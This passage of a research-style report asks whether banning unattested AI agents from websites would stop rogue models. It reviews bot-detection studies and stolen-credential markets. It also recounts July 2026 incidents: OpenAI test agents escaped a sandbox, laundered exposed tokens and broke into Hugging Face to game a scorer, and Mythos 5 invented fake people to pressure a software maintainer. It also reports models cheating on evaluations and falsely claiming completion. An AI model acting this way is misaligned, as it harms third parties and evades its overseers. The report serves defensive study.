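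The site recorded each visitor's browser fingerprint (technical details such as screen size, fonts and time zone) and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They scored it by F1, which combines missed detections with false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither.

Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82, because some agents run in the same kind of browser and share a fingerprint. Behaviour alone scored 0.999, and the two together scored 1. The agents did not move a pointer across the page as people do, and those that pressed keys pressed them much faster and more evenly than the students.

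Wang and colleagues then turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan. These fully blocked one agent, Manus, while the other six finished their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues suspect Cloudflare recognised the agent because it identifies itself.

This is a problem for a ban, because a site that relied on these controls would refuse the agent that announced itself and admit six that did not. The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare, because Wang and colleagues did not test its paid products and had trained their own classifier on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents. But a small site is likely to be on a free plan.

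*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, in 16 configurations, against a wider range of defences, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. Four configurations got past a combination of open-source defences, and ten got past a combination built around Cloudflare's tools. The open-source agent OpenClaw got past every defence, as did Claude for Chrome when it ran on Sonnet 4.5.

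Yet Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six agents from people by combining evidence from the network connection, the request headers and the browser, which the defences did not fully use. A site that invested in better detection could probably enforce a ban against today's ordinary agents much more thoroughly than these free tools do.

### If agents changed their behaviour

Most of these agents were not trying hard to hide, and the scores fall when conditions change. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers this score, though that would not matter to a site that wants to refuse all agents. Adding browser fingerprints brought the score back to at least 0.93, but those fingerprints largely reflect the machines the agents ran on,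 so the improvement may not carry over to other machines.

Some behaviour is easy to change. In the forum task, Wang and colleagues told the agents to type their text instead of pasting it. Only Claude switched, although it left less than a thousandth of a second between keystrokes, faster than any person can type.

Agents' attempts to disguise themselves have so far worked rather badly. Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth modes often made agents easier to detect, partly because altering some details of a browser can leave them inconsistent with the rest. This may not last, since these were off-the-shelf settings and a capable model with a strong reason to pass for a person might do much better. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which the signs they identified become somewhat less useful.

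FP-Agent's classifier can output only "human" or one of seven known agents, so it has no category for an unfamiliar agent. A rogue model with its own browsing software could end up in any of these categories, including the human one. Wang and colleagues think the difference between agents and people may extend to agents they did not study, but they did not test this.

Detection also takes time. The classifier's accuracy levels off after about a minute of activity when it uses both kinds of evidence, and after about three minutes when it uses behaviour alone, by which time most of the agents had finished. A site relying on it therefore has to let a visitor begin and then intervene before the harmful step. That might work for a shop, where the harm comes at checkout, but not for a site that holds confidential documents.

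### Which agent is it?

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tried to tell agents apart from one another as well as from people. They ran six agents 30 times each on a site with features such as a fake button, a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel, and a delayed pop-up. Thirty people and three conventional web crawlers also visited the site.

The classifier was right 86% of the time using the timing of requests, 82% using request headers, 77% using details of the encrypted connection and 100% using behaviour. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked so similar at the network level that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from its connection details or headers, but it could tell the three apart by how they used the mouse and keyboard. Results were much weaker early in a visit, with an F1 score only a little above 0.6 after three requests.

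Attribution could help a site catch laundering. If a browsing agent appears in an account that a person has always used by hand, the site has a reason to ask for confirmation, even though the password is correct. A request that carries one platform's signature but behaves like another company's software would also be suspicious. Both clues would raise d, though the first gets weaker as more customers hand their logins to agents.

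Attribution identifies software but not its user. Kang and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish two agents with identical back ends and decision-making. A rogue model that rented an agent platform might therefore look like the platform's other customers. The researchers did not test an adversary that adapts, and they leave that experiment to future work. They argue that imitating a person convincingly at every level would take substantial resources.

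All of these studies involve few people, while a busy site receives many human visitors for every rogue model. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). At a shop with a million human visits a month, even a 1% error rate would turn away 10,000 of them. Wang and colleagues' participants were also all undergraduates. People who use voice control or a screen reader may well type and click more like an agent.

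### A test that agents are supposed to pass

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit AI agents and keep out simple scripts. Some services now cater to agents, and a script can flood them with junk using almost no computing power, whereas a model has to use some for every answer.

For each test, the service fills in a template with random facts to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and a question whose answer it can calculate. The visitor has to read the report and answer the question. Eight language models got 96.5% of their answers right, while two scripts that Xu and Li wrote for comparison got 21% and 4%. Each answer used 1,647 tokens (fragments of text that models process) on average, and median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

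Xu and Li also tried to tell people, scripts and agents apart without a challenge, using 720 visits to a shopping site. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on a shopping task they had not seen in training, and the best made no errors. The visits included scripts that posed as people or as agents. But only twelve people took part, and four of them made all the human test visits.

The test does very little to keep out rogue models, since a rogue model is a language model and passes. Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass, and that an attacker could use a model to get in and then switch to a script. Their test might be more useful to a site that wants to admit small unattested agents without being overrun by scripts. Even there, how much it raised an attacker's costs would depend on how often the site repeated the test.

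### Opening accounts and passing identity checks

A rogue model that has not stolen a credential might apply for one. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) measures some of the skills this would take. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, designed the benchmark to track whether models could copy themselves across the internet without human help. It contains 20 evaluations with 65 tasks in total. In one evaluation, a model has to sign up for a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to pass a simple "know your customer" check, the kind of identity check a bank makes on a new client.

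The institute tested seven leading models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten seems reasonable, because a rogue model may be able to retry easily. Models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

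They failed the identity check completely. The institute took this as a sign that models would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without human help. But it expected scores to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures combine several skills, so they are not a success rate for identity checks. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves to new machines and keeping access to them.

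Those later stages may have become easier since. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* describes tests by Palisade Research in which leading models broke into remote computers and copied themselves there. The percentages in the title are the models' success rates. But these tests measure intrusion, and a model that can break into a computer may still fail an identity check.

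The original RepliBench result suggests that strict checks at sign-up would push a rogue model towards stolen accounts or human helpers. Relying on that result for long would be unwise, because even the models behind the summer 2025 figures are well over a year old. A site that assumes a model cannot pass its identity check should probably retest that assumption with each new generation of models.

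### From test subjects to real adversaries

Failures in these experiments carry over to the real world better than successes do. If a detector misses ordinary commercial agents that are barely disguised, it will almost certainly miss a rogue model that is trying harder to hide. A perfect score against the same agents is much weaker evidence, because it shows that detection is possible at present but gives little idea of how well the detector would work against an adversary that had studied it.

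The experiments also fix the route of entry in advance. When Nguyen and Husain's checkpoint refuses an outsider without credentials, the trial ends, so the outsider never tries to obtain any. The results therefore give no estimate of displacement.

AI models do not reliably approach a test the way the experimenter intended. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models in 475 runs each and that all five cheated. Some looked up answers online or targeted systems unrelated to the task. In a test that a set-up error had made impossible, one model used an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

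Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. RepliBench also had the opposite problem, because some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or claimed to have finished without doing anything. A measured success rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a determined model could do.

These experiments are also limited because they simulate identity checks. A model that passes a simulated check has not faced a bank's fraud team, and the AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in practice. Testing against live services would be more realistic, but it can hurt people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents with internet access acted against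 real people. The institute has since resumed most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder to find out how a model would fare against the identity checks that real services use.

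## Incidents in which AI models used other people's accounts

In July 2026, AI models taking hacking tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute got onto the live internet. OpenAI's models used other people's accounts, and a model at the institute created accounts for people who did not exist. No experimenter had chosen the models' route in advance, so these incidents give some idea of what models try when they can choose.

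### From exposed tokens to Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models and datasets. Users' programs sign in with tokens, which are bearer credentials, and users sometimes leave a token in a file that anyone can read.

OpenAI's agents were using other people's exposed tokens two months before the July break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, an agent in a training run on 13 May was looking for a missing protein file, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and searched there with an exposed token. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens. They created a repository in a user's name, requested access to two restricted datasets, and set up a program on Hugging Face's machines to relay their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the break-in. The May incidents do suggest that agents use other people's credentials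 in fairly ordinary work, not only when asked to hack.

In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do at full strength, and had put each agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that they could leave notes for one another on a server that supplied software packages, and reach the internet through it.

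OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. They came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

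The agents first collected places to work from. On 9 July they took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a relay. That evening they found a leaked login for an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept files and further credentials there until 13 July. They also sent requests through free web tools that need no login, including a web-page screenshot service. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The Decoder, citing an OpenAI update, reports that the agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

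On 11 July they uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing software, which let them obtain secrets from its servers and then run commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud services and messaging system.

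Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions in its timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem connected to the test.

### What the credentials did and what software flaws did

Stolen logins and software flaws alternate in this story, and a ban on unattested agents could bear on only some of the steps.

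| Date | What the agents gained | What let them in |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 26 May | Use of Hugging Face accounts and a relay on its machines | Exposed user tokens |
| 8–9 July | The open internet | Flaws in OpenAI's package server |
| 9 July | A relay on Modal | An application open to anyone, which they then exploited |
| 9 July | Storage at Organization 1 | An exposed login |
| 10 July | The ability to upload to Hugging Face | 14 exposed user tokens |
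| 11 July | Secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then control of some of them | Flaws in its dataset processing |
| 11–13 July | Internal clusters, code, private network and messaging | Credentials taken from those servers |

The exposed tokens gave the agents the access of ordinary Hugging Face users, so they could read what those users could read and upload datasets. To gain control of the company's servers, the agents also had to exploit the flaws and use credentials they found once inside.

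Still, the tokens may have been necessary. Wijk and colleagues describe agents trying to open Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, and OpenAI told the researchers it had not seen any attempt succeed. Without an account, the agents would have had trouble uploading anything, so they might never have reached the flaws. A human attacker could have registered in a few minutes, so the tokens mattered mainly because these agents had trouble registering. This fits the *RepliBench* finding that models struggled with identity checks, although Hugging Face's sign-up is presumably much easier than a bank's.

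An agent noticed a restricted dataset at about 08:00 on 9 July and asked the others for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found working tokens at about 09:40 the next day. At the 5% daily chance of detection used earlier, a one-day delay gives the developer only about a 5% chance of stopping the model before it gets credentials, compared with 40% for a ten-day delay.

### What a ban would probably have changed

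Nobody has rerun the incident with a ban in place, so the answers here are inferences from what the agents did.

A ban would probably have changed little at Hugging Face itself. The agents presented valid tokens, which the site issues so that users' programs can sign in, so an unsigned program with a valid token is normal there. Programs mostly use these tokens with APIs, which Web Bot Auth does not cover. Hugging Face could also require a signature from an accepted operator. The agents would then have needed a second credential, but the rule would also apply to every student who runs a download script.

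There is a little evidence on what the agents would have done if refused. Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as coming from bots because they arrived from an OpenAI server, which was a crude form of the ban. The agents then looked for ways around it, and OpenAI says the relay on Modal was useful to them when they could not reach Hugging Face directly. Displacement (q in the gain formula) therefore looks close to 1 here, but this is only one case, and these agents had days to work and no labour costs.

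Some datasets on Hugging Face are open only to people whom the owner approves. One agent chose a particular stolen token to request access because that user's account looked better established than the alternatives. A few agents got approval for some datasets. OpenAI saw no agent successfully open an account, so those requests presumably went out in the names of real users. An owner who checks an applicant's profile is doing roughly what a vetting scheme does, and stolen tokens let agents apply under the profiles of established users.

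The storage account at Organization 1 is a similar case. The agents held a valid login to a service where automated uploads are routine, so a ban would have made little difference unless it also applied to logged-in programs. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond the use of that one account.

A ban might have had some effect on the agents' use of free web tools. These tools require no login, so the agents were not using a stolen identity there, and an operator could in principle have refused unsigned automated requests. The agents would then have lost some of their relays, but they had others, and enforcing the rule would make a tool that accepts anonymous requests from everyone much less useful. The ban would also fail if it accepted signatures that a tool added to its own traffic. A screenshot service, for example, opens other people's pages on a customer's behalf, so a site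 would receive a genuine signature from a respectable company and no indication of who had requested the screenshot. The service would in effect be a small agent platform, and its signature would have let the agents through.

A ban would have done nothing to secure the application on Modal. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code (statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the person who put it there is unknown. An owner who has not set a password is very unlikely to require signatures. Modal could by default require a login from everyone who connects to its customers' applications, but that is ordinary access control and would work just as well against people.

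A rule about visiting agents is poorly suited to the last stage, which took place inside Hugging Face. Workload attestation might have helped when the agents used a stolen key to join the Modal machine to Hugging Face's private network. A check of the machine's identity should have rejected an unrecognized machine. Attestation would have been less useful against the agents' commands on Hugging Face's own servers, since those servers belonged on the network.

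All this assumes that the agents could not have got themselves onto the ban's list of accepted operators. Only that list could have kept them out, since a requirement to sign messages would not have stopped agents that invented their own signing scheme. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and a few agents responded by publishing keys and signing important messages. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 keys and 429 signed messages. Like an unvetted Web Bot Auth key, these keys did not show who held them. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

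OpenAI would surely be on that list. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents broke further into OpenAI's systems and read 956 secrets from the service where it stores credentials. OpenAI does not report that a key for signing web traffic was among them. With such a key, the agents could have visited websites as fully attested OpenAI clients.

### Who was behind it?

A ban might be worth having for a different reason if signatures help victims find out whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and says that the model behind it is unknown. It suggests either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download. It does not mention the possibility that an AI company's own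 test had escaped. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged strange activity on the package server, but nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

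The two companies connected the breach with OpenAI's agents four days after the disclosure and about twelve days after the agents first reached the internet. Two of the three clues came from borrowed credentials and a borrowed account, which supports the earlier point that laundering leaves records. But the records were useful only when both companies compared what they had.

Signed traffic might have helped Hugging Face identify the source faster for requests that came straight from OpenAI's package server. The agents had no reason to sign these requests themselves, so the server would have had to sign everything that left it, including traffic that nobody at OpenAI had planned for. Hugging Face would then have seen OpenAI's signature on requests that used an unrelated user's token. That mismatch is suspicious in itself, and Hugging Face could have called OpenAI before publishing anything.

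However, Hugging Face already had evidence of this kind. Its records included the name of an OpenAI server, and its systems had rejected some requests because they came from that server. Apparently nobody had made the connection to OpenAI by 16 July. A signature might have saved a few days, because it is easier to search for than a server name and harder to dismiss as a coincidence, but investigators would still have had to find it among many thousands of events.

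Signatures on the relayed traffic would have given investigators little help, or even distracted them. Requests from the application on Modal would have carried either no signature or one that pointed to Modal or its customer. Requests through the screenshot service would have pointed to that service. Investigators would still have had to ask these companies for their logs and work backwards, much as they do now. A token is even less useful to them, because it identifies the user whose account the agents had taken over.

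Most of the delay was on OpenAI's side. A security tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package server. They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company is judging with hindsight, but if it is even roughly right, monitoring the agents at OpenAI would have helped more than having other services check their signatures. Monitoring would not help with a model running on computers that no developer is watching, and signatures would not help much either, since such a model would be unlikely to sign with its developer's name.

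Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them did. One noticed the exposed credentials but decided that reporting them was not its task.

### Fake people and a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute had an incident in the same month. It ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models. According to the institute's account in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

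Some of these actions involved an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into the project and made up online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The model Mythos 5 created the fake accounts. The AI Security Institute says no harm resulted.

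The maintainer's position is close to that of the deceived human, one of the four routes. Everyone who installs the project's code trusts that it is safe if the maintainer has approved it. Mythos 5 therefore did not need the maintainer's password. It needed the maintainer's approval, and it tried to fabricate some public support for giving it.

A ban looks more promising here than at Hugging Face. Mythos 5 did not start with a stolen login, so a service that recognised it as an unattested agent at sign-up could have refused to open the accounts. That would require a reliable detector, and the free tools that Wang and colleagues and Fayolle and colleagues tested missed most of the agents they faced. An operator's signature would also help less than it seems to, because the deception relied on several accounts appearing to belong to different people. Only a check that ties each account to a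 different person would have addressed that directly, and it would be a heavy demand on volunteers who report bugs under pseudonyms.

OpenAI's agents were more reluctant to manipulate people. One of them gained access to an email account through the application on Modal and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It proposed this to the other agents, and one vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security. The first agent complied, although agents on the same message board went on to break into Hugging Face. Relying on such reluctance would be rash, given what Mythos 5 did in a comparable position. But the routes a rogue model uses may depend on its training as well as its abilities, and a site cannot know in advance which routes it will use.

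### How much these models resemble a rogue one

Both incidents happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to what a customer's agent will do on an ordinary task. They may be a better guide to how a model would behave after copying itself elsewhere, since the copy would run without its developer's filters and instructions.

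A model running on stolen or rented computers would find it harder to reach the scale of this incident. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once and allowed some of them far more computing than its customers can buy. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. A rogue model would have to find and pay for that much computing itself. It might manage to run only a handful of copies, but these could still search public files for exposed tokens.

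The aims were different as well. Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to pass a test by stealing its solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most of them wanted something narrower, information on how the test was scored, so that they could pass by fooling the scorer. They had AI models sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and for about 60% the main motive was to understand or get at the scoring program. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, and they warn that it made mistakes in the analysis.

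The agents showed little interest in surviving. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to crash or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. They also seldom reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. A rogue model that feared shutdown would probably have been more careful, for instance by quietly using one token instead of sharing 14 among hundreds of agents. That would have made it slower and less destructive, but also much harder for Hugging Face to notice.

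Neither incident involved confirmed self-exfiltration. OpenAI's report describes agents taking data, source code and credentials, but no copying of model weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to weights in response. The agents controlled outside machines and accounts for several days. A model would need such control to set up a copy of itself, but these agents used it to work on their test.

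Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and again the cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic then searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The search did not cover the incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

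That search of one company's records was thorough, and it is reassuring about that company's tests, but it doesn't show how many rogue models there are elsewhere. Developers and testers discovered all of these cases with the help of logs of what their agents had done, whereas a website that receives a valid token has only its own records. If a model has used a stranger's account sparingly and for an unremarkable purpose, the site has probably treated the activity as normal use.

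## Stolen keys and hijacked accounts: supply, lifespan and countermeasures

OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in one public dataset. Another rogue model could expect a similar find only if many working credentials are in circulation and some of them give access to the service it wants. Nobody has measured this for AI models, but people have been stealing and selling credentials for years, and several security companies publish counts of them.

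### Keys in public code

Programmers often write passwords or API keys directly into their code and then upload it to GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone may be able to read it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new "secrets" (keys, passwords and the like) in public uploads in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million of them were for AI services, up 81%.

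The count of 28.65 million comes from software that scans uploads for text that looks like a credential, so it doesn't show how many of these apparent credentials work. GitGuardian can check whether some kinds of key still work, but it has no such check for 46% of the secrets it rates critical, because passwords, private keys and custom tokens have no standard format.

The lifespan of leaked keys is more worrying. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked. That is a share of the secrets that passed the first test, so it shouldn't be applied to the 28.65 million. The rate was 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Owners who cancel a leaked key seem mostly to do so fairly soon, and few cancel one later. GitGuardian says this is because replacing a key can break the software that depends on it.

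In three other collections, only about one secret in ten was known to work. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that 3,760 of 33,185 secrets that malware had taken from programmers' machines were known to work, as were about 10,000 of 80,000 on servers that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since some secrets can't be checked.

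GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it has an interest in reporting alarming totals. It points out that leaks are growing faster than the number of programmers. But uploads grew by 43% in 2025, so the average upload was slightly less likely to contain a secret than a year earlier. GitGuardian also concedes that a working key is not necessarily dangerous. It may belong to an empty test account or only give access to weather forecasts.

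A rogue model that needs computing power or access to a language model can use any of a great many keys leaked in public code, including the 113,000 DeepSeek keys GitGuardian found. Public code is a poor place to look for a login to order from a particular shop or read one hospital's files, because the logins people use on websites mostly leak in other ways.

### Logins from infected computers

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token, usually stored in a cookie, so the person doesn't have to type the password on every page. Anyone who copies the token can usually get into the account without the password or a one-time code. Infostealer malware collects these tokens from infected computers, along with saved passwords and keys, and criminals sell them in bundles.

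SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026) counts 8.6 billion stolen cookies, 18.1 million API keys and tokens, and 6.2 million credentials and cookies for AI tools. SpyCloud sells protection against this kind of theft, and the cookie total probably includes many that have expired. For 2025 alone, Security Boulevard (2026) reports SpyCloud figures of 642.4 million credentials from 13.2 million infections, or about 50 per infection. A notable share of the infected machines had antivirus or similar software installed.

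Okta, a company that sells login software, checked which tokens in a batch of stolen data had passed their expiry dates. The data came from 5,871 infected machines, and criminals gave it away on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers.

| Provider | Login tokens found | Not yet expired |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) |
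| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) |

The same batch contained only 24 working API keys for AI services, about one for every 245 machines, so live sessions are far easier to find than keys on ordinary people's computers. Okta checked only the tokens' expiry dates, which doesn't show that they would let a thief in. An unexpired token may still be useless if the owner's employer has reset the account or accepts logins only from certain network addresses.

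Figures on completed account takeovers are much smaller. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints between January and late November 2025, with losses above $262 million, roughly $51,000 per complaint. The full-year loss was $359.7 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). These figures can't be used to estimate how many shop or email accounts thieves take over, because the FBI's warning covers bank, payroll and health savings accounts, and many victims never complain to the FBI. In most cases the criminals got in by deceiving the owner, often by posing as the bank's staff.

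Software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into organisations' networks, for the first time in the 19-year history of the telecoms company Verizon's annual review of data breaches (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). In the 2026 edition, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, software flaws were the first step in 31% of breaches and stolen credentials in 13% (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). However, credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, a password-management company. The Hugging Face break-in similarly combined software flaws with stolen credentials.

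Access is also cheap. SpyCloud, drawing on Verizon's report, says access to an organisation's network sells for around $700 with an ordinary account and $1,300 with an administrator's. Some stolen logins are free, like those in the batch Okta examined. A rogue model with a small budget could buy access it couldn't steal, if the seller had the right account.

### The trade in stolen AI access

Security researchers call the theft of access to language models "LLMjacking". *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the first reports to May 2024 and describes how a few thefts grew into a resale business. Unlike most buyers, a rogue model might want a stolen key so that it can run more copies of itself. With a key to its own developer's service, it could do this at somebody else's expense, without copying its weights anywhere.

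The best-documented case of resale with stolen keys comes from a lawsuit. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group took API keys from Microsoft customers, shared them and used them to generate thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure service. To Azure, these requests appeared to come from paying customers. The four people named in the complaint appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. The group also sold access to others, with instructions for producing the images, according to Microsoft's statement in The Hacker News (2025).

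*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) covers a larger operation but is weaker evidence about stolen keys. It reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, and links part of the activity to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the normal price. But the sessions hit decoy servers that the researchers had put online, so they measure attempts, not victims. The attackers were also mostly looking for AI servers with no password, which a thief can use without stealing a credential.

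Individual losses can be large. Okta cites one organisation that lost nearly $1 million, another that lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen API key, and a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill. These three striking cases don't show what a typical loss is. CyberInsider repeats a widely quoted figure from the security company Sysdig, that an attack in 2024 could have cost more than $100,000 a day.

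Discounts are not a good measure of theft either. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) found sellers offering 70–90% off, but some of them get their supply from free trial credits on accounts opened under false names.

The victims in these cases noticed because the bills were enormous, and resellers have to run up large bills to make money. A rogue model that needed only a modest amount of computing could avoid running up a conspicuous bill by spreading its use over several keys.

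### Drift: a trusted agent's tokens in the wrong hands

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to their customer records in Salesforce using OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without knowing the user's password. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, kept the access tokens this created, and Salesforce treated anyone who presented one as Drift.

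An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's cloud systems, and took the tokens, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from customers to between 8 and 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for more credentials. None of this required a mistake by a customer. Most customers probably saw Drift as just an approved app, but connecting it made their data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud, according to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025).

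Larsen told CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and accounts of the case often give 700 as the number of victims. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers. Some of the 700 may have lost very little. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was untouched and that the breach had exposed one email account. Hundreds is a reasonable estimate of how many organisations the intruder could reach, but the number that lost data is less certain.

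On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token for Salesforce, and Google said the attacks then stopped. This single action succeeded in closing the route for all customers at once, but it came late. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, found in its logs that the intruder first signed in on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after the tokens were revoked.

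Revocation also missed some credentials. The intruder had used other Drift tokens to read a few companies' email on 9 August, but Google did not confirm this and cancel the tokens until 28 August. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with ordinary API keys had to cancel those keys themselves, and Salesloft was still urging them to do so in September. The stolen support cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers had presumably pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

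As far as anyone knows, people carried out this theft, but a rogue model with the same tokens would have had the same access. Drift was a known company's product and would very likely have been on any list of accepted agents. A ban would have shut out Drift's smaller unattested competitors but still let in the intruder using the stolen tokens.

### Tying a credential to a key

All of the thefts so far rely on bearer credentials. Services can replace these credentials whether or not they ban unattested agents, and doing so works against human thieves too.

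The most direct remedy is proof of possession, in which the service binds each token to a private key when it issues the token and refuses any request without a fresh signature from that key. A version for browsers, Device-Bound Session Credentials, ties a login session to one device so that a copied token won't work on another. A thief who copies a token from public code, a support message or infostealer data can't use it unless the private key was there too.

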